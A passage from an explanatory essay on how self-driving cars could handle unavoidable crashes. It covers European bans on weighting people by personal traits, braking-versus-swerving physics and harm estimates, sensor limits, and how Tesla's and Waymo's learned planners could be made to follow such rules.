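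Sometimes the effect comes from more accurate physics. Suppose an engineer refines the Munich harm formula by estimating each pedestrian's mass from height. In the earlier example, a 75 kg pedestrian's velocity changed by about 9.5 m/s in the collision. A 25 kg child's would change by about 9.8 m/s. The formula now gives the child a slightly higher harm value, so the planner is slightly more likely to hit the adult. Many people would welcome this, but the German and EU bans make no exception for weightings that favour children. Neither law specifies whether this is a weighting by age or a better estimate of injury.

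In other cases the effect comes from treating everyone alike. Suppose a person is about to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the prediction program uses a walking speed of 1.4 m/s for everybody. It predicts that after three seconds the person will have walked 4.2 metres and left the lane. An older person walking at 0.9 m/s will have walked only 2.7 metres and will still be in it. If the car has to choose a path three seconds ahead, the program will wrongly predict that the path through that spot is clear. The program has no information about age, but using the same speed for everyone endangers only the slower person.

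The engineer could correct the prediction as soon as the person starts to walk, or allow for a wide range of speeds from the beginning. The second option would make the car more cautious near every kerb. The engineer cannot sensibly withhold height, speed and position from the planner in the way that they could withhold age. The planner needs these to work out where people are and where they will be, so removing them would increase everyone's risk of being hit.

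Size can also matter in a legal test. The 2026 amendment sets requirements for automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h. The car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path and keep a safe distance based on the "smallest relevant object". The regulation defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to, and lets the manufacturer specify it. In one test, an examiner places an object of this size in the car's path, for instance behind a curve on a ramp, and the car must stop.

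If a manufacturer specified a test object one metre tall, the test would not show how the car reacts to a toddler of 80 centimetres. The requirement doesn't mention age, but almost everyone shorter than that object is a small child. A car that hit the toddler would still have broken the duty to avoid all collisions, though the examiner might have had no warning. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for further scenarios, so it could correct this if it noticed.

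Testers looking for unequal effects more generally would have to compare how the car behaves towards different groups. They would need to know the age or disability of the people in their test scenes, even though the car must not use that information. The wording of the German and EU bans covers weighting based on a personal characteristic but does not mention neutral inputs that affect groups differently. A court might or might not extend the bans to such inputs.

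Both bans also apply only when a crash is unavoidable, but ordinary driving already distributes risk, as bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, notes. If a car gave shorter pedestrians less room in ordinary traffic, it would expose children to more danger on every trip. The prohibition would not cover that danger, because it is avoidable, though other safety requirements might.

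### How an authority checks compliance

In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority must grant the permit under section 1e if the vehicle meets the technical requirements and the manufacturer has supplied a binding declaration that it does. The manufacturer must also carry out a risk assessment and show the authority how it did so. Section 1e does not prescribe a test for the ban on using personal characteristics.

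The EU procedure gives the authority more to examine. According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the manufacturer submits documents, and the authority judges whether the evidence in them is correct and complete. The manufacturer's analysis has to cover how the system makes decisions, including in emergency manoeuvres. The authority then makes spot checks to confirm that the safety argument is logical and that the manufacturer has implemented it. It also tests selected functions on a track and observes the car in real traffic. Some confidential material stays with the manufacturer, where the authority may inspect it.

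These powers would be enough to check a planner that works from a list of objects. An inspector could ask to see the fields, trace the few that contain personal information, and check that no weight depends on them. But Ciuffo and colleagues offer no guidance on the emergency clause that contains the ban, so two authorities could reasonably ask for different evidence. One might accept a statement in the manufacturer's documents, while the other might want to verify it in the code.

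Track tests would be a weak substitute for reading the code, because a car can brake correctly for every dummy and still contain a forbidden weight that affects only a rare choice between two people. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the tests in the draft EU regulation mainly examined how the vehicle behaves towards other vehicles. It considered this insufficient for cities, where the car would meet many pedestrians and cyclists.

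The new UN rules move further from fixed tests. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after the cars are on the road. China's representative told the negotiators that her country was preparing a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

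## Whether the car can tell in time whom each path would harm

A ban on personal characteristics keeps information from the planner, while a ranking or a set of weights depends on having information. In the last second or two before a crash, the software has to work out which paths the car can still follow, who is on each of them, and how badly a collision would injure those people. If it cannot do this in time, a rule on whom to harm will have little effect.

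### Speed and control

Himmelreich doubts that a crashing car could choose its victim, because a trolley case requires that the car be unable to avoid a collision but still have enough control to determine who gets hurt. He suspects that these two conditions rarely occur together.

Himmelreich considers two ways such a case might arise. In the first, the car breaks down. When one part fails, others are likely to fail too, and a car that has lost all its systems can neither avoid the crash nor choose its victim. He admits that parts will not always fail together. In the second, the car works perfectly and a pedestrian appears without warning. At low speed the car may have time to choose, but the harms are unequal, because the pedestrian might die while a passenger whose car hits a wall might only be injured. At a speed that would certainly kill the passenger, the car probably has too little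 control to choose. He offers this as a worry, not a proof, because it depends on engineering facts he could not settle.

The low-speed case is a problem mainly for philosophers, who want the two harms to match so they can study one moral consideration at a time. Engineers don't need the harms to match. If the wall would bruise the passenger and the other path would kill the pedestrian, a planner that weighs risks can choose the wall more easily than if each path would kill someone. Keeling grants Himmelreich's claim for the sake of argument and denies only that it makes trolley cases irrelevant, so his reply does not settle the engineering question.

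Suppose a car reacts in 0.3 seconds and its tyres can slow or turn it at up to 7.5 m/s² on a dry road. To miss a pedestrian in the middle of its path, it has to move about 1.2 metres sideways, which is half the width of a car plus half the width of a person. At full grip, the sideways move takes $\sqrt{2 \times 1.2 / 7.5} \approx 0.57$ seconds at any speed.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer around the pedestrian |
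|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7.1 m | 7.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 17.0 m | 12.0 m |
| 100 km/h | 59.8 m | 24.0 m |

At 30 km/h, a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop is also too close to steer around them, so Himmelreich is right about slow cars. At higher speeds, a car can be too close to stop but still have room to steer, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed and steering distance only in proportion to it. This happens at 50 km/h when the pedestrian appears between 12 and 17 metres ahead, and at 100 km/h when they appear between 24 and 60 metres ahead.

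The table understates the distance needed to steer around someone, because a real car needs time to turn its wheels and body. If that takes 0.2 seconds, the steering distance at 50 km/h rises from 12.0 to 14.8 metres. A car that steers around someone at 100 km/h is still travelling at 100 km/h and pointing out of its lane, and it needs more grip to straighten up. Himmelreich's two conditions can therefore both hold at once, but only within a narrow range of distances in a city and, on faster roads, with a high risk of losing control afterwards.

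### Davnall's argument for braking in a straight line

The philosopher Rebecca Davnall argues that, because of this risk, a car about to crash should always brake in a straight line rather than swerve while braking. Her argument, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), covers a well-maintained car that would hit a different object on each path, neither of them a road vehicle.

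Her argument starts with the friction between tyres and road. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily at rest against it, so static friction holds it there. If the tyre starts to slide, the weaker kinetic friction takes over. Braking and steering share the maximum force that static friction can supply. A car that steers hard must therefore brake less, and so hit whatever it hits at a higher speed, or it will skid.

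A skidding car may spin and no longer hit things with its front. Car makers slope the bonnet to lift pedestrians out of the way and build crumple zones to protect the occupants, and both work best head-on. Davnall quotes research by D. C. Richards, who put a driver's risk of death at 3% in a frontal impact at 30 mph and 25% when another vehicle strikes the side at the same speed. People can also predict and avoid a car more easily if it slows down in a straight line. Schoolchildren who have run into the road may leap back towards the pavement, into the path of a swerving car.

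Davnall claims that braking is always the least risky choice given what the car can know, not that it always turns out best. Designers could justify a swerve only if there were a very large difference between the people on the two paths and the car could detect it. The car would also have to know whether the verge hides a ditch, how high the kerb is, and whether someone is about to step out of a shop.

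Davnall limits the conclusion to crashes that involve only one vehicle, which excludes Goodall's bus on the bridge. If a truck is coming head-on, braking to a halt does little to reduce the force of the collision, and mounting a low kerb might be safer. If a tarpaulin blows into the car's path while a truck is following too closely, the car should not brake at full force. Davnall still thinks an emergency stop is good enough to consider as a general policy when other vehicles are involved, but she calls her justification incomplete.

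Krügel and Uhl direct their objection to "hitting the brakes" at her, among others. That objection concerns ordinary traffic, so it does not apply to her advice for the last second, which has to be judged on its physics.

### A pedestrian 15 metres ahead

Take a car at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. It travels 4.2 metres before it reacts, which leaves 10.8. A car that starts at speed $v_0$ and brakes at a rate $a$ over a distance $s$ arrives at

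$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2as}$$

so braking at 7.5 m/s² brings it to the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it arrives at about 33 km/h. If it swerves without braking, it reaches the same point in 0.78 seconds. In that time the tyres can move it sideways by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, which is 2.3 metres on the dry road and 1.5 metres on the wet one, and its speed stays close to 50 km/h.

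The car can also brake and steer together. Both draw on the same grip, but they act at right angles, so they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$a_{\text{brake}}^2 + a_{\text{steer}}^2 \le a_{\max}^2$$

A car can steer a little with only a small loss of braking. If it reduces its braking from 7.5 to 7.2 m/s², a loss of 4%, it can also accelerate sideways at 2.1 m/s². Davnall's image of a budget wrongly suggests that each additional bit of steering reduces braking by the same amount.

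| Manoeuvre | Sideways movement, dry | Speed on arrival, dry | Sideways movement, wet | Speed on arrival, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | None | 20 km/h | None | 33 km/h |
| Brake, and steer just enough to miss | 1.2 m | 23 km/h | 1.2 m | 38 km/h |
| Swerve without braking | Up to 2.3 m | About 50 km/h | Up to 1.5 m | About 50 km/h |

Comparing the harm requires a curve relating impact speed to injury. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, whom Davnall quotes, found that a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A risk that grows by a factor of 2.3 for every 10 km/h fits both results. If the risk is 10% at 50 km/h, it is 3.7% at 38 km/h, 2.4% at 33 km/h, 1.1% at 23 km/h and 0.8% at 20 km/h, although the last two figures are extrapolated below the speeds they compared.

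Suppose a second person may be standing beside the lane, hidden behind a parked van, where a swerving car would hit them. On the dry road, braking in a straight line gives the first pedestrian a 0.8% risk of death. Swerving without braking spares that pedestrian but gives the second person, if there is one, a 10% risk. The two manoeuvres are equally dangerous when the chance that someone is there is about 8%, so the car should swerve if that chance is 7% and brake if it is 10%.

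Grip matters just as much, because a 7% error in estimating it can reverse the ranking. With a 10% chance that the second person is there, swerving carries a total risk of 1.0%, and braking looks better at 0.8%. But if the road allows braking at only 7.0 m/s² instead of 7.5, the braking car hits the first pedestrian at 23 km/h, the risk rises to 1.1%, and swerving would have been better. On the wet road, braking becomes the safer choice only when the probability that the second person is there reaches 24%, but the swerve is also less likely to work. If the sideways force takes 0.2 seconds to build up, the car moves only 0.8 metres sideways and hits the first pedestrian at nearly 50 km/h.

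With a 10% chance that someone is behind the van, the calculated risk on the dry road is about 0.1% for braking and steering together, compared with 0.8% for braking alone. This supports Goodall's preference for combining the two and is evidence against Davnall's "always". Davnall would presumably answer that the plan leaves no margin for error. If the real grip limit is 7.2 m/s², braking uses all of it and leaves none for steering. If the steering responds 0.2 seconds late, the car moves 0.8 metres sideways and hits the pedestrian with its corner. But it does so at about the speed it would have had anyway, so trying to steer does little extra harm unless the car skids. The likelihood of a skid depends on the car and the road surface, and Davnall's general argument includes no figure for it.

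The result changes if someone is certainly standing in the other space. The car then has a choice between two people, and braking in a straight line carries the lower risk, at 0.8% compared with 1.1%. The difference is small and assumes that the two people are equally easy to injure.

### What the sensors can establish

A car can have very little time to tell whom each path would harm. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby.

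Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, before it hit her (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the contact was near the front-right headlight, that the child had minor injuries, and that the car came to rest in its own lane almost immediately. Waymo also claimed that, in its own model, a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph (The Washington Times, 2026).

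If the car braked at 7.5 m/s², it slowed from 17 to 6 mph in about two thirds of a second. Braking required detecting only that something was in front of the car, but choosing another path would have required establishing in the same time that none of the other children was on that path or about to run onto it. Parked vehicles hid part of the street from the sensors, and more computing could not have revealed what was there.

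A car may also be unable to count the people on each path. Davnall imagines three people in the road and two on the pavement, with the car's sensors unable to detect from the side whether a third and fourth person are standing behind those two. If they are, a rule meant to protect the larger group would steer the car towards it. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, confirms that current systems cannot always determine how many people are involved, but gives no error rates. He works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he writes in a personal capacity.

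Planners already rely on the type of road user, but the software's classification can change from one reading to the next. KQED reported that before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the software classified a woman as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. If a rule gave each type a different weight, the preferred path could change with each new label, and a car that starts to steer one way and then the other wastes tire grip on both maneuvers.

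It is even harder for the car to tell who is inside other vehicles. In a case that Davnall takes from Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, a school bus brakes suddenly in a tunnel in front of an autonomous car, while another car with two passengers is overtaking on the left. From behind, the sensors would detect a bus and a car, and the software would have to guess how many people were in each. A guess based on averages could be badly wrong, since about half of the crashed driverless cars in Jang's study had nobody inside.

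Vehicles could in principle transmit this information. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair expect that each car will eventually know the traffic situation everywhere along its route. Hölzer thinks they greatly overestimate the technology. Davnall adds that cars would have to receive the data constantly, because a crash would be over before they could query a database, and that tracking pedestrians this way would be a massive breach of privacy. People with money would also find ways to deceive the system.

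The sources agree that a car would have difficulty judging people's ages. Hölzer writes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status. Davnall points out that clothing hides differences in build and that people age so differently that judging their age by sight is extremely difficult. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, doubts that a car could judge ages accurately enough to decide, for example, whether people who had run into the road were old enough to be responsible for it. A car could often tell a small child from an adult by height, but it would have little evidence for telling a 20-year-old from a 70-year-old.

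Age can affect the outcome even when no rule refers to it. Sensors have more difficulty detecting children because they are smaller, and Hölzer regards part of this disadvantage as a physical limit that engineers can reduce but not remove. Other groups may be rare in the training data. Developers may not notice differences in detection unless they measure it separately by size or skin tone. In the example with the pedestrian 15 metres ahead, a car that reacts a tenth of a second later hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h instead of 20, which raises the risk of death from 0.8% to 1.3%. The harm from late detection is thus larger than the difference between the two paths a rule would have to compare.

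### How well harm models predict injury

Even if the car knows who is on each path, it still has to predict their injuries. The Munich formula and the other harm models described earlier base this prediction mainly on the speeds involved. Pickering and Burnham name the pedestrian's age and the vehicle's size and type as the other main influences on a pedestrian's injuries, but hold them fixed to simplify the model and its ethics.

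Published estimates of a pedestrian's risk of dying in a crash differ considerably, even for similar speeds. A common road safety statistic, which Davnall calls a simplification, is that a pedestrian hit at 30 mph (48 km/h) has a 20% chance of dying. Pickering and Burnham report an 11% chance at higher speeds, 50 to 60 km/h, from a British study of 108 crashes with pedestrians.

An error of this kind matters little when there is a pedestrian on each path, because it raises or lowers both risks together. It matters more when the software compares a pedestrian with a vehicle occupant, because the two need separate risk curves. If the pedestrian curve is twice as high as it should be and the occupant curve is correct, the car in effect counts each pedestrian as two people, even though nobody chose that weight.

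For people in vehicles, the angle of a collision can matter more than its speed. In Richards's figures, a driver's risk of death is 3% in a frontal impact at 30 mph, 17% in a frontal impact at 40 mph, and 25% in a side impact at 30 mph. A harm estimate based on a frontal collision at 30 mph will therefore be too low by a factor of about eight if the car spins and another vehicle hits its side at that speed.

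The risk of death also varies from person to person. Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old, a drunk passenger twice as likely as a sober one, and a woman 28% more likely than a man. If pedestrians differ by similar amounts, age alone outweighs the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% in the choice between two people. Braking in a straight line would then be more dangerous if the person in front were 70 and the person to the side were 20. Under the German and EU bans, the planner could not use their ages even if it had them.

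Deaths are also only part of the harm. In the American and British studies that Pickering and Burnham review, about a third of severe pedestrian injuries occurred below roughly 30 km/h. Unlike a planner that minimised severe injuries, one that minimised deaths would treat a collision at 20 km/h as nearly harmless. The two could therefore rank the same paths differently, particularly if one path risked hitting several people slowly and the other risked hitting one person fast.

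These figures suggest that harm models can separate a slow crash from a fast one but not two crashes at similar speeds. Goodall goes further and writes that experts can confidently predict the outcome of only the most catastrophic crashes. A harm model can still be useful without predicting individual outcomes. If it gives each of 10,000 pedestrians a 1% risk of death and about 100 die, its estimates are good, even though it could not have identified which 100. Such estimates may be all a manufacturer needs for a fleet, but they are much less useful for a rule that has to rank two particular people.

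### When a probability is enough

Designers of risk-based planners reply that a car never needs certainty. Goodall asks whether a car should change lanes if it estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear.

The Google patent gives illustrative harm scores of 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 10,000 for a collision with a car coming up from behind. The calculation below assumes that the car will hit the pedestrian if it stays in its lane and she runs out, and will collide with the other vehicle if it changes lanes and there is one in the blind spot. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 100,000 = 63,000 for staying and 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 for changing lanes. The car should therefore change lanes, and it should still do so if the pedestrian were one-tenth as likely to run out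 or the blind spot were ten times as likely to contain a car.

The two people in the earlier example are a different matter, because their risks differ by a factor of only about 1.3. In general, if each estimated risk could be too high or too low by a factor of $k$, the planner can be sure of its ranking only when

$$\frac{R_{\text{higher}}}{R_{\text{lower}}} > k^2$$

If each estimate might be wrong by a factor of two, the higher risk has to be more than four times the lower one. Errors that affect both estimates equally don't count towards $k$. When the estimates are closer than this, a planner can still choose the lower one, and over many crashes it will do better than chance if its probabilities are any good. But it will often choose the wrong path, and neither the manufacturer nor an investigator could tell from its calculations when it had.

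Probabilities also limit what a ranking of people can do. Suppose a programmer gives a child twice the weight of an adult, but the sensors cannot tell them apart. If the software assumes that every pedestrian has a 20% chance of being a child, everyone has a weight of 1.2, and the rule never changes which path the car takes. The rule has an effect only when the sensor data support different probabilities for different people. That is possible far more often with a ranking that puts pedestrians ahead of cars than with one that puts the young ahead of the old.

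A rough probability is most useful before an emergency begins. The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* points out that a car moving faster than walking pace cannot avoid a child who runs out at the last second, and that walking pace is far too slow for traffic. Engineers therefore have to choose a compromise speed, which they can do without knowing anything about a particular child. If a child appears five metres ahead, a car travelling at 27 km/h, about the speed of the Waymo in Santa Monica, hits the child at about 15 km/h. A car travelling at 20 km/h stops with more than a metre to spare. NHTSA is investigating this earlier choice too, by asking whether the Waymo exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time.

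### Rules that need less information

Some proposals avoid most of these estimates by relying on where people are rather than who they are. Lawlor reaches much the same conclusion as Davnall, but for a reason unrelated to tyres. He imagines seven people waiting to cross a road. The first runs and gets safely past the car's lane, five follow and are caught in it, and the last stays on the pavement. If only numbers mattered, the car could swerve into either of the two who are alone. Lawlor expects most people to find driving onto the pavement clearly worse. He explains this with the idea that pavements, crossings and traffic islands are safe spaces, where people should remain safe even if hitting one of them would save more lives.

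Lawlor's rule is that a car should not swerve if this would put anyone else at risk. The software would not have to judge blame, which he thinks it could not do. In another of his cases, a freak wind blows two pedestrians into the road, and a car could hardly tell them from people who had stepped out carelessly. A map can show where the pavement is, but the person who has reached the other half of the road is harder to classify. Lawlor treats her as being in a safe space because she is allowed to be there, and software would need traffic law and a good deal of context to work that out.

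United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, already sets three conditions for an evasive manoeuvre, according to Hölzer. The manoeuvre must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. It must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path, or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake so hard that its driver cannot cope. Until cars can estimate these risks reliably, Hölzer wants braking to be the default in every crash, because swerving adds uncertainties that the system cannot control.

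Under the second condition, the car may not steer into one person to spare another, whoever they are, so it cannot use a ranking of people to choose a path. The software can check this condition fairly easily because the planner already predicts whether a path overlaps another road user. The first condition is harder to check because the software has to compare the expected harm of steering and braking to show that steering is at least as safe. For the pedestrian 15 metres ahead, a 7% error in the estimate of grip was enough to reverse that comparison.

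## Whether a learned driving model can be made to follow such a rule

Even a rule that needs little information has to affect the part of the software that picks the path. If the planner has a written cost function, an engineer can add the rule in a few lines of code. Himmelreich suspected that philosophers were writing answers for software that engineers no longer make. By 2026 he was largely right about Tesla and Waymo, two of the best-known companies, because both use neural networks to generate the driving. The companies disagree about how to build these networks, which affects where a rule on whom to harm could go.

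### Tesla's single network

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, describes in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) one large network that takes in camera images and other sensor data and produces the car's next action. It runs 36 times a second, according to *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (天天值得买, 2026), a Chinese account of a later talk. Thirty seconds of input come to about two billion tokens, the small pieces the software divides its data into. The output is about two tokens, for steering and acceleration. An engineer looking for the place where the software compares hitting a cyclist with hitting a parked van would find only the network's numerical parameters.

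Tesla's older software had separate programs for perception and planning, which were easier to debug. Elluswamy says the link between them could lose critical information, such as how uncertain the car was about the scene, and that running times varied. He also says that "codifying human values is really difficult". In his example, a car on a two-way road can avoid a puddle by moving into the oncoming lane. A programmer would have to specify how bad the puddle is compared with the risk of using the wrong side of the road, though anyone looking at the scene can tell that the lane is clear and the car should go round. He calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, and argues that a network trained on human driving learns what humans value.

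A cost function can handle this puddle better than he suggests. Suppose it assigns 2 to driving through the puddle and 20,000, the figure in the Google patent, to a head-on crash. With a long, clear view, the chance of a head-on crash while going around the puddle might be one in ten million, which adds only 0.002 to the total for going around, so the car goes around. If a bend hides the lane, the chance might be one in a thousand, which adds 20, so the car drives through the puddle.

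The hard part is setting the right penalty for puddles of every depth, and then for potholes, fallen branches and the chickens that Elluswamy shows crossing a road. He makes the same point about braking, since passengers dislike a car that brakes late or dawdles, and the right moment to brake changes with speed. Human drivers have supplied millions of examples of these judgements but very few of choosing whom to hit.

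### Waymo's three modules and separate check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a network with three modules:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, radar and lidar (laser) readings over time. It produces a list of objects, along with numerical descriptions whose format the network learned in training. Waymo designed it for fast reactions.
- The driving VLM is a vision-language model, a network that works with both images and text. It interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this module can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.
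- The world decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, and generates trajectories.

During training, Waymo adjusts all three modules based on errors in the final driving action. It then uses this large model to train a smaller one that can run in the car.

A separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described this layer as a "hard backstop" that tests plans against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo also calls it an AI-based system that uses reinforcement learning and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI, so it is more than a list of hand-written rules, and some of its judgements may be as hard to inspect as the ones it checks.

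### How far apart the two designs are

Each company criticizes the other's approach. Waymo warns that it is hard to understand how a network makes decisions when it turns raw pixels directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. He says Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety bar. Elluswamy calls the older modular systems brittle.

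Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes a good case that both sides exaggerate their differences. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, not how many parts it has, and Waymo trains its three modules this way. Tesla's network can also output objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, which help engineers debug it. Wayve, another company that promotes a single network, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram. The companies have commercial reasons to stress the differences. Investors like a radically new design, while strict safety standards would favour Waymo, which has years of driverless testing.

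In both designs, a trained network proposes what the car does. The most relevant difference is that Waymo's design has a validation layer that can veto a proposal. Elluswamy mentions nothing equivalent in his 2025 talk. An engineer who wanted a car to follow a rule on whom to harm could try putting the rule in the training examples, the reward, a validation layer, or written instructions to a language model.

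### Training examples

The consultant Brad Templeton wrote in *Letting policymakers handle the trolley problem* (Robohub, 2016) that you can't easily program a rule into a neural network. You can only show it examples of people following the rule, much as Basl and Behrends suggested. To teach a network to put people before property, developers might show it thousands of scenes with a pedestrian ahead and a parked car to the left, each paired with a path into the parked car.

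Real examples of such choices are too rare to teach a model the rule. Templeton guessed that a driver has to choose whom to kill about once in 100 billion miles. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's fleet generates about 500 years of driving every day. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 130 million miles, so if Templeton is right, even this fleet would record such a choice only about once every two years. The recorded driver would probably have reacted by reflex, so the example would be a poor guide to the values the model should learn.

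The engineer would have to simulate the scenes instead. Tesla has a network that generates video from all of a car's cameras, in which its engineers can make another vehicle cut across the car's path. Templeton warned that a network trained on simulated danger may learn to rely on features that exist only in the simulation. If simulated pedestrians move a little too smoothly, for example, the network might learn to apply the rule only to people who move that way.

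Training on examples makes a response more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It can also have unintended effects. Theodoridis and colleagues found that a model given extra training on emergencies began to brake hard in ordinary scenes. If the car still hits the pedestrian, the engineer has no faulty line of code to fix and can only add more examples and train the network again.

### The reward in reinforcement learning

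In reinforcement learning, an engineer can state the rule as numbers. Waymo already trains its cars in simulation with rewards and penalties. Elluswamy suggests using Tesla's simulator similarly, letting the network drive and checking that it doesn't collide with anything for a very long time. A reward that penalises every collision equally wouldn't train the network to choose one collision over another, so the engineer would have to penalise some collisions more heavily.

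Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, did this in a simulator. Their reward gives 25 points for reaching the destination and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. These penalties already rank road users. They also make hitting a cyclist no worse than driving onto an empty verge, though Li and Okhrin probably didn't intend that as a moral judgement.

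The ethical part of their method is a separate cost. At each step, the software calculates the Munich planner's risk cost with equal weights, leaving out the responsibility term. Training looks for the driving policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit $\eta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le \eta$$

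Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ is the ethical cost, and $\gamma$ is a factor that makes later steps count for less. The training algorithm applies a penalty weight to the cost, raising the weight while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average falls below.

Li and Okhrin found that dangerous moments are rare even in simulation. The cost was close to zero at most steps, so the network had little to learn from. They therefore made the algorithm replay a stored moment more often if its outcome differed sharply from what the network had predicted. Suppose 999 ordinary moments each have a prediction error of 0.01 and one near-collision has an error of 5. Picking moments at random would replay the near-collision 0.1% of the time, while picking them in proportion to their error would replay it about 33% of the time (5/(9.99 + 5)).

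The network was trained on 1,300 traffic scenes from a public Waymo dataset for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second each, about 42 hours of driving. It was then tested on 75 other scenes. The table gives the average risks under the strictest limit, $\eta = 0.6$. The selfish cost includes only the risk to the car itself.

| Training method | Cost | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
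| No cost or limit | None | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Full method | Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Full method | Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Without the extra replay | Selfish | 0.154 | 0.044 |
| Without the extra replay | Ethical | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | Selfish | 0.158 | 0.044 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | Ethical | 0.213 | 0.046 |

A written formula can change how a learned policy treats other people. With the full method, the ethical cost reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with no cost, and by 28% compared with the selfish cost. In one scene with a cyclist ahead and heavy oncoming traffic, the car trained this way stayed behind the cyclist, while the versions without the extra replay or the memory tried to overtake.

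In the other rows, without the extra replay or the memory, the ethical cost led to more risk for others than the selfish cost did, even though the formula was the same as in the full method. An engineer could not have predicted this from the formula alone. Risks also varied a great deal within each version. The lowest average, 0.071, had a spread of 0.074.

The limit also applies only to the average cost across drives, so a policy could comply and still behave terribly in the one drive that ends in a crash. Nine drives with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 6 meet a limit of 0.6, as do ten drives with a cost of 0.6 each. Li and Okhrin also gave the network accurate positions, for at most eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. A fifth pedestrian would have been missing from its input, so it could not have followed a rule that compared a group of four with a group of five. The network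 chose only a sideways position, a speed and a duration, from which conventional formulas computed the final path.

Their test scenes came from recorded traffic, where a car can usually avoid a crash. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, studied unavoidable crashes. They wrote 200 scenarios, each a list of 40 numbers that included how many pedestrians the car would hit if it continued, swerved left or swerved right. Under their utilitarian rule, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. A network trained with rewards from the simulated environment, without human feedback, reached a peak accuracy of 90.3%.

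The researchers also trained a version in which most of the reward came from people's judgements of which of two trajectories was more ethical. It answered correctly in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have done about as well or better.

Mbrice and colleagues explain that their raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and that the network learned ethics as people practise it. This is only partly convincing, because a preference for self-sacrifice does not explain why the network sometimes swerved right but never left. There were also only two raters, and the paper's training curves show the learned reward levelling off while performance under the rule got worse. A poor estimate of what the raters wanted would explain the result at least as well.

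After two million training steps, the network gave the right answer 90.3% of the time. The input already contained the number of pedestrians on each path, so one line of code that picked the smallest number would have followed the rule perfectly. Training makes sense for judgements that nobody can write down, like Elluswamy's puddle example, but it is a roundabout way to implement a rule that somebody can already state.

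### The validation layer

Of the four places, the validation layer comes closest to a hand-written rule. An engineer could write a condition such as "reject any trajectory that enters a pavement with a person on it". If the car's sensors detect the person and the layer works, the car will not follow such a trajectory, however the network was trained. *Commit2Drive* (2026) similarly states that training encourages research systems that combine driving with language to act consistently with their text, while guaranteed constraints come mainly from rule-based programs outside the network.

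A filter needs an allowed trajectory to fall back on, and in an unavoidable crash there may be none. A condition that forbids collisions would then reject every trajectory, as the hard constraint did in the case of the van and the cyclist. The engineer could have the filter fall back on the trajectory with the least estimated harm, as the Munich planner does, but it would then need the same estimates of injury and probability.

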